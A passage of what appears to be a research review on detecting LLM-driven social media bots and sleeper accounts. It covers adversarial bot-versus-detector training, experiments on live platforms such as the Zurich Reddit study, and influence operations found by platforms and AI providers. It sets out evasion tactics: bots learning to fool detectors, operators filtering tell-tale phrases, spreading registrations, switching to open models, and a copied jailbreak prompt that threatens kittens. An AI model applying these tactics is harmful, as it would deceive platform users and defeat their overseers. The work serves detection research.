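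The final bot's tweets were still noticeably longer than people's, averaging 176 characters against 94. Training had reduced the average from about 250, but the bot had learned to get past this particular detector, not to match people in every respect. A different detector might have been able to use the remaining difference in length to identify the bot.

The contest against one adaptive bot made the detector somewhat better at finding other bots, but the detector still did not work well in general. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 44% on one outside dataset and from 50% to 53% on another.

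### Agents that coordinate without instructions

In theory, group detectors should work because bots with a common purpose leave shared traces. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, simulated a small network in which researchers can look for such traces. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3.

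The researchers varied how much the ten campaigners knew. In one setting they knew only the goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised setting they reviewed their results every five steps and adopted a common strategy. Nobody told them how to coordinate or chose their actions for them.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
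|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of re-shares that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Agents that knew their teammates coordinated almost as strongly as agents that planned together. The first column matters more for detection. Agents that didn't know who else was in the campaign still wrote very similar posts, and their re-shares overlapped two and a half times as much as those of ordinary agents. An operator who hid the bots from one another, so that catching one wouldn't expose the rest, would still leave these traces, because they come from the shared goal and perhaps the shared model.

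Orlando and colleagues didn't run a detector, so we don't know how many campaigners one would catch or how many ordinary agents it would flag by mistake. Half of the ordinary agents disagreed with the other half, which lowers the similarity among them. A fairer comparison would be with sincere supporters of the same candidate, who also repeat slogans and share each other's posts. The simulation also advanced in steps, with a random draw governing when agents acted, so it can't show whether timing would expose LLM-driven bots as it did the Rome election bots.

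The agents also had no reason to hide, because their instructions rewarded visibility and no platform suspended them. Bots that lose accounts when they look too alike might learn to re-share less, though this would make the campaign somewhat less effective. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a repeat with 500 agents gave consistent results, and that the researchers believe platforms could detect such joint behaviour even when each post looks genuine. The measurements make that plausible for a campaign in progress, but they don't cover the months before it, when sleeper bots would have no candidate or hashtag in common.

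### How closely the laboratory matches a platform

The laboratory tests reproduce part of the historical cycle. EvoBot gradually reduced a fixed detector's performance, and retraining restored some of it. In La Gatta and colleagues' data, detectors also improved once they had examples of the new bots. Historically, though, defenders often recovered by finding a different kind of signal, as when they moved from examining single accounts to examining groups. EvoBot's detector kept the same inputs, so it could only get better at using the signals it already had. That may be why the contest settled at a level that favoured the bot.

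The cycle is also much faster in the laboratory. All four rounds of EvoBot's training took about ten hours per community on eight consumer graphics cards, whereas the first paper on digital DNA appeared about two years after the Rome election. These times aren't directly comparable, because Kong and colleagues' detector received every new bot tweet with a correct label, while in the Rome case somebody first had to discover that there were bots. Cheap computing shortens the time it takes to build a response much more than the time it takes to discover that one is needed.

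The bot's performance against the detector also does not transfer directly to real platforms. EvoBot could query the detector thousands of times at no risk, while a real operator may lose an account each time a platform's detector judges one.

Simulated bots may be harder to detect than those now in use. A detector that used only the order of an account's actions correctly classified 88% of accounts in Fox8-23 but only 55% in BotSim-24, where the researchers had tried to disguise the bots' activity. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the bots in Fox8-23 were found after accidentally exposing themselves in their tweets, and the dataset would miss more careful networks. However, most of the simulated bots ran on small or dated models. Operators now have access to much better ones, so the tests may understate how well a bot can write.

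None of the experiments includes a switch from harmless to harmful behaviour, which defines a sleeper bot in the stricter sense. Doshi and colleagues' bots argued from the first minute, and the reserve accounts in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment were inactive until the program activated them. A direct test would let LLM-driven accounts chat among real users for months, freeze several detectors, then activate the accounts and record how many each detector caught before and after activation. Qiao and colleagues' simulator could shorten the wait, since it gives every bot its own clock and can run through a long history quickly. But the simulator can't supply the replies, friendships and complaints that real users would produce over those months, and a platform would have to rely on some of these to find the bots.

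## Experiments that placed bots on live platforms

When researchers put their own bots on a real platform, they know which accounts are bots and can count how many the platform catches. Historical datasets can't provide that count because they contain only the bots that somebody found. Different teams have run such experiments before and since language models became able to write convincing posts. Their results give the closest comparison between the two eras, although the experiments differ in much more than how the bots wrote.

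### Facebook and Twitter before language models

In *The Socialbot Network* (December 2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues reported on 102 bots they ran on Facebook for eight weeks. They created the accounts by hand, and a central program controlled whom each bot tried to befriend. The bots posted random quotations from a website as status updates. They first befriended one another so that no profile looked friendless, and later cut many of those links to break up the tight cluster.

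The researchers limited each bot to 25 friend requests a day to avoid triggering CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop software). About 19% of randomly chosen strangers accepted. When the bots moved on to the friends of people who had accepted, the acceptance rate rose to 55%, and it reached 80% among people who had many friends in common with the bot.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts. The researchers concluded from Facebook's login messages that users had flagged these accounts as spam. They saw no sign that the Facebook Immune System, the defence that Stein and colleagues describe, had detected an organised campaign. All 20 had female profiles, so Facebook blocked 38% of the female bots and none of the male ones. This difference is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that people's reactions, rather than software, determined which bots Facebook blocked.

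The bots did much worse in an earlier pilot, where Facebook blocked 93% of 15 profiles that lacked the status updates and starter friends. Of the comparisons in these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much a cover life protects a bot, but it is rough because the pilot was small and changed two things at once. The researchers also used a pilot to work out how fast they could send requests, so some of those 15 bots may have sent them faster.

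In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues monitored 120 bots for 30 days. The bots followed people from assigned lists, tweeted or retweeted at random intervals and stopped overnight. Half took all their tweets from other people. The rest also posted text from a Markov generator, a program that strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real tweets. One example of its output was "take me to fernandos and you'll see".

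Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 accounts, or 32%. Freitas and colleagues report that "a large majority" of those were among the last accounts created, numbers 90 to 120. If that means at least two thirds, Twitter suspended at least 26 of the last 31 accounts and at most 12 of the first 89. The researchers suspect that by the time those later accounts were created, Twitter had become wary of so many registrations from the same block of IP addresses (they used 12 addresses).

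The bots that used the Markov generator were also more likely to lose their accounts, but the last 30 accounts all used it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the generator from the effect of being among those 30. Those accounts were in the less active half of the bots, so heavy posting is probably not why they were detected.

Users did not seem to mind the garbled text. Among the bots that survived, those that posted Markov tweets drew more replies, mentions and retweets than those that only copied tweets. If the text contributed to the suspensions, Twitter's defences detected it better than its users did. Using a language model would remove that clue but not the burst of registrations.

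### One-word posts on eight platforms

In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. They registered the bot accounts by hand. A script then logged in through an ordinary browser and posted material from OpenAI's GPT-4o or its image generator DALL·E 3. They checked the posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

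Facebook suspended the researchers' first three accounts as fake and left the fourth alone. Instagram did the same, and also cut off the linked Threads accounts. Threads required a phone number on the fourth attempt. TikTok set more CAPTCHAs than any other platform, so the researchers spaced their logins one to two hours apart. The other platforms took no action. The researchers guess that frequent logins triggered the suspensions at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that the empty profiles may have contributed.

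The researchers conclude that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent the bots. This finding is weak because they kept trying on Meta's platforms until an account survived. By then, Meta had stopped six of eight accounts (counting each Threads account and its Instagram account as one). On Reddit, the bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created, where it broke no rule.

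The experiment by Radivojevic and colleagues could not test whether platforms recognise text from a language model. For ethical reasons, the bots posted only the word "test", or on TikTok a video with that caption, and never interacted with anyone. As the researchers point out, a platform can't tell whether a model or a person wrote "test". The experiment measured how platforms responded to automated logins and posting, which a bot from 2011 would also have needed.

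### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran LLM-driven accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and they award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how software picked new posts and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 generated 16 candidate replies to each. Another model chose the best reply in a knockout tournament. For some posts, a model first estimated the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their history, and the reply was tailored to those estimates. For others, a version of GPT-4o trained on successful comments wrote the reply. A researcher checked every comment, and it was posted after a delay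 of at least ten minutes.

Reddit's automated spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, according to statements quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner, much as Facebook let phishers go on seeing their own messages. The other 13 accounts lasted through the experiment and were still active on 26 April 2025, when the forum's moderators named them in a public announcement, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025).

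Reddit's filters had therefore stopped 62% of the accounts, but nobody outside the research team had discovered the experiment. It came to light because the researchers wrote to the moderators in March, as they had planned to do once it ended. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had not known about it either (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), but that it had detected many of the fake accounts (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). Both statements can be true, because a spam filter can remove 21 accounts one at a time without anyone noticing that they belong together. Facebook had apparently done something similar in 2011.

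Neither Lee's statement nor the researchers' explains what set off the filters or when each account was banned, which makes the 62% harder to interpret. If the researchers registered new accounts to replace banned ones, some of the 13 surviving accounts may have been only a few weeks old.

The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's Rule 3 discourages users from accusing one another. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule did not stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts. Suspicious users could still have contacted the moderators privately, but the moderators say they did not know about the experiment until the researchers wrote to them.

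The accounts posted 1,783 comments, or about three per account per week, and received 137 deltas. In the draft's analysis, between 9% and 18% of comments earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with 3% for human users. The exact ratio is uncertain because the analysis left out more than half of the posts, which the users who wrote them had since deleted. But the operation clearly reached people even though most of its accounts were stopped.

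The moderators objected that nobody had consented to take part and that the bots had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers replied that people on the forum ask for counterarguments and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university formally warned the principal investigator, and the team decided not to publish.

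No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the Zurich experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the rhetoric and invented identities in 1,532 of the experiment's comments but involved no new accounts. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) describe a seven-day disinformation campaign by LLM-driven personas. They list results for the campaign's reach but not for how many accounts the platforms removed, and they do not make clear whether it ran on live platforms.

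*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a smaller trial on YouTube, which used a single account that identified itself as an AI fact-checker. YouTube removed many of the account's first comments, and the researchers suspect that either the links or the admission of being a bot was the cause. If it was the admission, a bot that hid what it was would have had fewer comments removed.

### Buying fake engagement

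Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga write harmless posts, buy likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them from commercial sellers, and count how much the platforms remove. They have done this six times since 2019, and it is the only test in this section that anyone has repeated over the years with roughly the same method.

NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2020) describes the first round of the test, in which Bay and Fredheim bought engagement for 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. They reported that about four fifths of it was still online four weeks later. The table shows what share of the bought engagement had disappeared after four weeks in each later round, using figures from the latest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026).

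| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| Instagram | 8% | 4% | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| YouTube | 3% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| X (Twitter) | 26% | 17% | 18% | 38% | 57% |
| TikTok | 0% | 15% | 3% | 0% | 32% or 17% |
| VKontakte | – | 0% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 0% |

(For TikTok in 2025, the report's table and its text disagree.)

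For the four platforms tested in every round, the simple average fell from 10% in 2020 to 7% in 2022, then rose to 17% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Enforcement against this kind of bot therefore got slightly worse before ChatGPT appeared and has improved a good deal since.

Removal of the accounts behind the engagement rose more sharply. Platforms removed about 20% of them in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, but 50% in 2025. The 2025 figure is an unweighted average of seven widely varying rates: VKontakte 96%, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. Without VKontakte, the Russian network, the average is still 43%, so VKontakte alone does not explain the rise. Some of the rise could be due to the sellers, because the researchers used a wider pool of them in 2025 and a new seller may have supplied cruder accounts.

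Removing a bot does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement. TikTok cleaned up the posts the researchers reported but not similar ones they had withheld, so at least part of its low score reflects a lack of routine attention rather than an inability to recognise fakes.

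User reports led to few removals. In 2019, more than 95% of the accounts the researchers reported were still active three weeks later, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*. In 2025, no platform removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts within five days, and X removed 2.5%. X had already removed most of the bots on its own, so the reported accounts may have been ones its systems had examined and passed.

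These bots are very different from LLM-driven sleepers. They mostly click, many buyers share them, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues contrast them with newer accounts that use AI-generated text to blend into conversations. The 28 accounts that published the researchers' own posts are a little more like sleepers, because half of their content was AI-generated. About two months after the test began, Bluesky had removed all four of the accounts on its platform and X had removed two of four, citing inauthentic behaviour. But the platforms may have been reacting to the fake followers and likes rather than to the posts.

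### What could explain the differences

The table puts the results side by side. Where the trigger is the researchers' guess, it says so.

| Experiment | Accounts | Duration | Blocked | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pilot, no cover (Boshmaf and colleagues) | 15 | not given | 93% | probably user reports |
| Facebook, with cover (Boshmaf and colleagues) | 102 | 8 weeks | 20% | user reports |
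| Twitter (Freitas and colleagues) | 120 | 30 days | 32% | shared IP addresses, garbled text (guess) |
| Meta's platforms, 2024 (Radivojevic and colleagues) | 8 | about 7 weeks | 75% | frequent logins (guess) |
| Five other platforms, 2024 (Radivojevic and colleagues) | 5 | about 7 weeks | 0% | – |
| Reddit, 2024–25 (Zurich experiment) | 34 | about 4 months | 62% | automated spam filters, reason unknown |
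| Bought engagement, 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) | 30,011 | 5 weeks | 50% (4% to 96% by platform) | not given |

Reddit blocked 62% of the Zurich accounts, while Facebook and Twitter had blocked 20% and 32% of the earlier bots. This gap may not mean that platforms became better at stopping bots as the bots became better at writing. Sampling error would be unlikely to produce such a gap if the accounts were independent, but each experiment's accounts shared an operator and often a connection, so a platform that catches one may catch a whole batch.

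The choice of platform could easily account for the gap. In 2025, the share of bought accounts that platforms removed ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, in the same weeks and with bots from the same market. The year matters too, since X removed more than three times as much fake engagement in 2025 as in 2021. With differences this large, comparing Facebook in 2011 with Reddit in 2025 can't isolate the effect of the language model.

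The experiments also ran for different lengths of time. If every account in an experiment had faced the same risk of removal each week, that risk would have been about 3% on Facebook, 9% on Twitter and 5% on Reddit. The apparent progress disappears because the rate for Reddit in 2025 falls between those of the two older experiments.

The Zurich accounts should have been hard to detect because there were only 34 of them and they commented rarely. Each comment argued against whatever view the poster held, so the accounts, unlike the Rome election bots, had no common message for a group detector to find. Reddit caught most of them anyway, which suggests that something other than what they wrote gave them away, perhaps how the researchers had registered or connected them.

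The researchers' caution could have affected the results in either direction. Most of the bots posted nothing harmful, so users and moderators had little reason to report them, and in Zurich a person checked every comment. A real operator would take more risks, but would probably also know more about avoiding detection than academics do. They could buy aged accounts or spread them over many more connections than Boshmaf and colleagues, who ran all 102 bots from a single machine.

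The clearest sign of the language model's own effect is who noticed the bots. In the 2011 experiment, Facebook blocked bots only after users reported them. On Reddit, every known detection came from spam filters, and the moderators of a forum devoted to close argument noticed nothing in four months. Better writing could explain this, because a bot that responds to what people say gives them less reason to complain than a stranger who posts random quotations. But people did not object to Markov-generated tweets in 2014 either, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Measuring it would require running LLM-driven bots and simple copying bots on the same platform at the same time, registered the same way. After the reaction to the Zurich experiment, a university would probably approve that only with the platform's consent.

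None of the experiments kept accounts quiet for months and then activated them, but their weekly loss rates suggest roughly how many accounts an operator would lose by waiting. At Reddit's rate, about 6% of accounts would survive a year, so an operator who wanted 100 sleepers after 12 months would have to start with about 1,800. At Facebook's 2011 rate, about 420 would be enough. These starting numbers are probably too high, because the risk is unlikely to stay constant. Twitter seems to have suspended mainly the accounts from one suspicious run of registrations, and an account that gets through its first weeks may be fairly safe until it does something new.

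## LLM-driven operations found in use

Operators have run LLM-driven accounts on social media since at least early 2023, often in networks far larger than the Zurich experiment's 34 accounts. Some networks gave themselves away. Investigators traced another through its email domains, and AI companies found several by looking at what customers asked their models to do. Each of these routes to detection misses some kinds of operation.

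### Fox8 and the phrase that exposed it

ChatGPT's refusals often contain the phrase "as an AI language model", and a bot that posts whatever the model returns will sometimes post a refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts.

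ChatGPT apparently wrote the bots' tweets and replies, while simpler rules seem to have determined when the bots acted. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency, posted stolen selfies and replied to one another. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, but the three websites dated from February 2023, so the operator had presumably bought or taken over old accounts.

Botometer, which Yang had helped to build, caught almost none of them. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, so the failure looks like a mismatch between its training data and these accounts, which could have occurred even if the operator had never studied the tool. TRACE-Bot later succeeded on the same network after training on examples of it, which is consistent with that explanation.

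Text detectors did little better. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave near-zero scores even to tweets in which the model had identified itself. OpenAI's classifier scored those tweets highly, so Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets. The best-performing threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84 on equal numbers of bots and people. If the scores followed bell curves, the published averages and spreads imply that this threshold caught about 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about a third of the people.

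The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored even "thank you" and "amen" above the threshold.

Group signals distinguished the bots better. Two fox8 bots were about twelve times as likely to have a reply between them as two other accounts that had used the phrase. Their follower counts within the network also clustered tightly around 14, whereas real users' counts vary widely. Yang and Menczer did not run a group detector. Because they had selected the accounts for sharing links, the shared links don't show how easy the network was to find, and the following and replying patterns are better evidence.

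### Meliorator and the Clemson reply network

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used AI to create fictitious profiles, many of them supposedly American. According to CyberScoop, they ran the accounts with software called Meliorator and had registered all 968 through the two domains. Investigators traced the email addresses and phone numbers behind the domains to the lead developer. GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm* reports that X then suspended the accounts voluntarily.

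None of that evidence depends on how the accounts wrote. According to the warrants, the accounts date from 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so a language model probably played no part in most of their early activity. Registration data can expose a network only if somebody looks for the pattern. X would have had the sign-up addresses from the beginning, yet the accounts lasted up to two years.

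The reply network that Clemson University reported that September is a clearer case of language model use. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified 686 X accounts that had together posted more than 130,000 times since January. The accounts only replied to other people's posts. A model wrote each reply to suit the post above it, usually in support of Donald Trump or another Republican. It also wrote harmless replies about sports such as hockey and baseball, probably as camouflage.

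The operators' mistakes revealed which models they used. In a reply in May, one account called itself a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions that anyone can download. Dolphin often added notes about its instructions, such as that the tweet did not mention gambling. Other replies mentioned saving kittens. Dolphin's creator had published a prompt that threatens to kill a kitten for every refusal, and the operators had evidently copied it.

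Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any account in the network during those eight months. The network's replies drew only about one like or repost for every 23 posts, though a typical reply got several dozen views. Like the Rome election bots, these bots did not respond when somebody answered them, although their operators had a language model that could have kept the conversation going.

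A later network of more than 1,360 X accounts also replied in support of the Trump administration. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that about 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024, and that a quarter of the posts appeared faster than anyone could type. Both networks praised the Ohio politician Frank LaRose, and the new accounts appeared around the time of the Clemson report, so the same operators may have been starting again, though this is a guess. The Insider does not say whether a language model wrote the posts.

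### What a model provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote their comments and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, and none of their content went viral. The Hacker News (2025) adds that there were at least four campaigns, that the operator kept a structured record of each persona's history, and that the accounts had instructions to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm.

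This kind of control could weaken digital DNA, the method that compares accounts' sequences of actions, but whether it did so here is unknown. A model that reacts to each post in character could make the sequences more varied, but using one set of rules for all the personas could also make the sequences alike.

Anthropic found the service by analysing conversations in bulk, using software that groups and summarises them and classifiers that check requests and replies. A social media platform can't analyse an operator's conversations with a model in this way. Before a sleeper bot activates, its posts may give no hint of its purpose. But an operator who uses a hosted model often has to explain that purpose to the model, so the model's provider can have evidence of intent that the platform lacks.

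Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes nine influence operations. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from OpenAI, and the other seven began with Anthropic's own detection or research. One operation used Claude to rewrite news for about 70 fake news sites. More than 250 fake X accounts promoted the sites. Investigators connected the sites to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency, and Anthropic believes it stopped the operation before it built a real audience. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are.

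An AI provider can see the text its service generates but not where that text is posted, so its investigators have to search for matching posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such search. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 from an account with 827. The audience therefore probably mattered more than the writing. If that holds generally, an operator gains more from an account with a real following than from a better model.

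OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, in which case each company sees only a fragment of the operation. Operators who download an open model can run everything on their own computers, where no provider can read the instructions, refuse a request or close an account.

A refusal by one model may do little to stop a campaign. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for help with the report. Other reports from this user describe 300 operators in one province and tests of the Chinese open models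 DeepSeek and Qwen.

Even so, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, by the operators' own count. Platforms can still observe a campaign's accounts when the model provider cannot see how its model is being used. The Clemson network also did not become more careful after switching to Dolphin, an open model, which generated many of its most revealing posts.

### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

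On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected was Chinese. About 200 of the accounts had posted against AI data centres in the United States. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts had been doing.

TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill looked for the data-centre posts in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts, none with any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

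Language models were involved in at least part of this. Linvill recognised some of X's examples from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which had appeared in June. That report describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, who generated comments and cartoons about electricity prices. Accounts on X posted them under the same hashtag. There is no public evidence on whether the other 199,800 or so accounts used language models.

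The size of the farm is not evidence of AI, since Twitter suspended a Chinese network of about the same size in 2019, well before ChatGPT (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). In the 2026 case, X did stop some LLM-assisted accounts after a handful of posts. But these were new accounts that began posting their message immediately, so they are a poor guide to how X would handle sleeper accounts. The propaganda researcher Samuel Woolley also pointed out to reporters that the companies reporting on this campaign have an interest in data centres.

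### Searching election posts for small campaigns

All these discoveries began with a lead of some kind. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in PLOS ONE on 25 November, Grimme (2026) tried to find AI-written campaigns without a lead. He mixed messages written by a GPT model into streams of real posts, so he knew which were artificial. He compared several programs that judge one message at a time. The best was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that researchers often adapt for classifying text.

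The method then adds up the program's verdicts by time, user and topic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people each post once about a topic in an hour. If the program wrongly flags 5% of human posts, it will flag about 10 of these, give or take 3. If a small campaign adds 20 AI-written posts and the program catches 90% of them, the count rises to about 28. False flags alone would almost never reach that total, so the count can expose the campaign even though no single verdict is reliable.

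The method recovered clear patterns in Grimme's synthetic campaigns. He then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found a growing amount of AI-generated content, with coordinated activity across users, time windows and new topics.

The election result is harder to trust than the synthetic one because nobody knows which of the real posts a model wrote. With the same hypothetical error rates, the program would flag 5% of posts if none were AI-written and 5.85% if 1% were. All the flagged posts would be false alarms in the first case, and about 85% in the second. A rise in the flagged share over time is more informative than its level if the false positive rate stays constant. It may not, because election slogans are short and repetitive, and short posts caused errors by OpenAI's classifier in the fox8 study.

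Adding up verdicts doesn't fix this, because false alarms can cluster too. If a program mistakes a popular slogan for machine-written text, it will flag hundreds of sincere supporters within the same hour, and they will look like a campaign. More people also used AI to edit or translate their own posts as 2024 went on, which could cause a rise in flagged posts without any bots. The Clemson network would be a useful check, since its 686 accounts were active during the same election and many of their posts are known to be machine-written.

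### Operations that made no mistake

The table shows how the main networks came to light.

| Operation | Accounts | Known activity | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox8 | 1,140 | early 2023 | refusals posted by mistake |
| Meliorator | 968 | 2022 to 2024 | email domains and phone numbers |
| Clemson reply network | 686 | 8 months, still active when reported | lead not stated; leaked prompts confirmed AI use |
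| Paid service using Claude | over 100 | not given | Anthropic's analysis of conversations |
| Data-centre posts on X | at least 59 | January 2026 | X's enforcement; OpenAI's investigation |

An operator could have avoided the first kind of exposure with a simple filter that blocks posts containing "language model". For this reason, Yang and Menczer say fox8 is probably "the tip of the iceberg". Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that researchers find most such networks by chance or through outside tips. DW quotes an X user who took the many mistakes of another network in 2024 as a sign that nobody was reading its tweets before they went out.

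The paper's figures imply that all 1,140 fox8 accounts had posted the revealing phrase, so the sample excludes any bot in the network that had not yet done so. The accounts averaged only 1.06 self-revealing tweets each. If all the bots posted such tweets at random and at the same rate, an average that low among accounts with at least one would mean that only about one in ten bots had posted any, and the full network would have had roughly 11,000 accounts.

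The follower lists suggest a smaller number. The average bot had 74 followers, 14 of them in the sample. Even if all 74 were bots and the bots followed one another evenly, the network would have had about 6,000 accounts. Both estimates are crude, and the first would be too high if some slips fell outside the tweets the researchers collected. But they suggest that the known accounts could be a minority of fox8.

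X and OpenAI independently found two of the same operations. X suspended the data-centre accounts in January, months before OpenAI published its report, and OpenAI found that X had also suspended accounts in a second Chinese campaign. If separate searches keep finding the same operations, relatively few of that kind remain hidden. But both campaigns were clumsy, and an operator who runs an open model, spreads out registrations and checks every post could escape both searches.

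The record is therefore good evidence that LLM-driven operations exist and that several got past individual detectors, but it can't be used to estimate what share of them platforms catch. Low engagement is also weak reassurance, because the operations that drew little of it may be the ones whose operators were least careful.

### Whether any of them was a sleeper

None of these cases is clearly a sleeper bot in the stricter sense of an account that behaves ordinarily for months before posting its message, though several come close in one respect.

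The operation closest in design to sleeper bots is a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian politics, which Anthropic reported in 2026. Its Turkish operator used Claude to build software for about 1,000 fake X accounts, each with "warm-up logic" that made it look real for a period before deployment. The software also regularly renewed the accounts' cookies and IP addresses. Anthropic does not say how long the warm-up lasted or how many accounts survived it, and it found no evidence that the operation reached real communities. The same report describes a surveillance company with more than 255 synthetic accounts. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had deployed them and suspects they were being kept for later use.

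Fox8 comes closest to sleeper-bot behaviour, since only about 3% of its bots' tweets linked to the three websites. But the accounts promoted cryptocurrency throughout, so most of their other tweets were not innocent small talk. The Clemson bots mixed politics with sports from early on. *Only Skin Deep AI Lifestyle Accounts Influencing Political Discourse* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that posed as models, artists and jewellery sellers while expressing partisan views. In each case, the cover appeared alongside the message instead of before it.

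Dormant accounts appear too, but without convincing personal histories. One X account in the campaign against Takaichi posted nine replies attacking Chinese dissidents in January 2025, then nothing until November. Zhang quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered before he restricted sign-ups. Bier was explaining how spam kept flooding search results during political unrest, and accounts used that way don't need a believable history.

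Operators do at least plan to build accounts slowly. The work reports behind the data-centre campaign recommended trustworthy personas with daily lives, lifestyle posts and backup accounts. Yet the accounts that Linvill found had posted only two or three times each. Commercial incentives may explain part of the gap, since clients who pay for volume give an operator little reason to spend a year on ordinary posts. One operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and a request on the Malaysian platform was for a million artificial views.

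True sleepers may be rare, or they may have gone undetected. The cases found so far don't show which is true, because a successful sleeper would look like an ordinary user to the platform and, if it ran on an open model, would leave no activity for a model provider to detect.

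## What platforms do about fake accounts and what it costs operators

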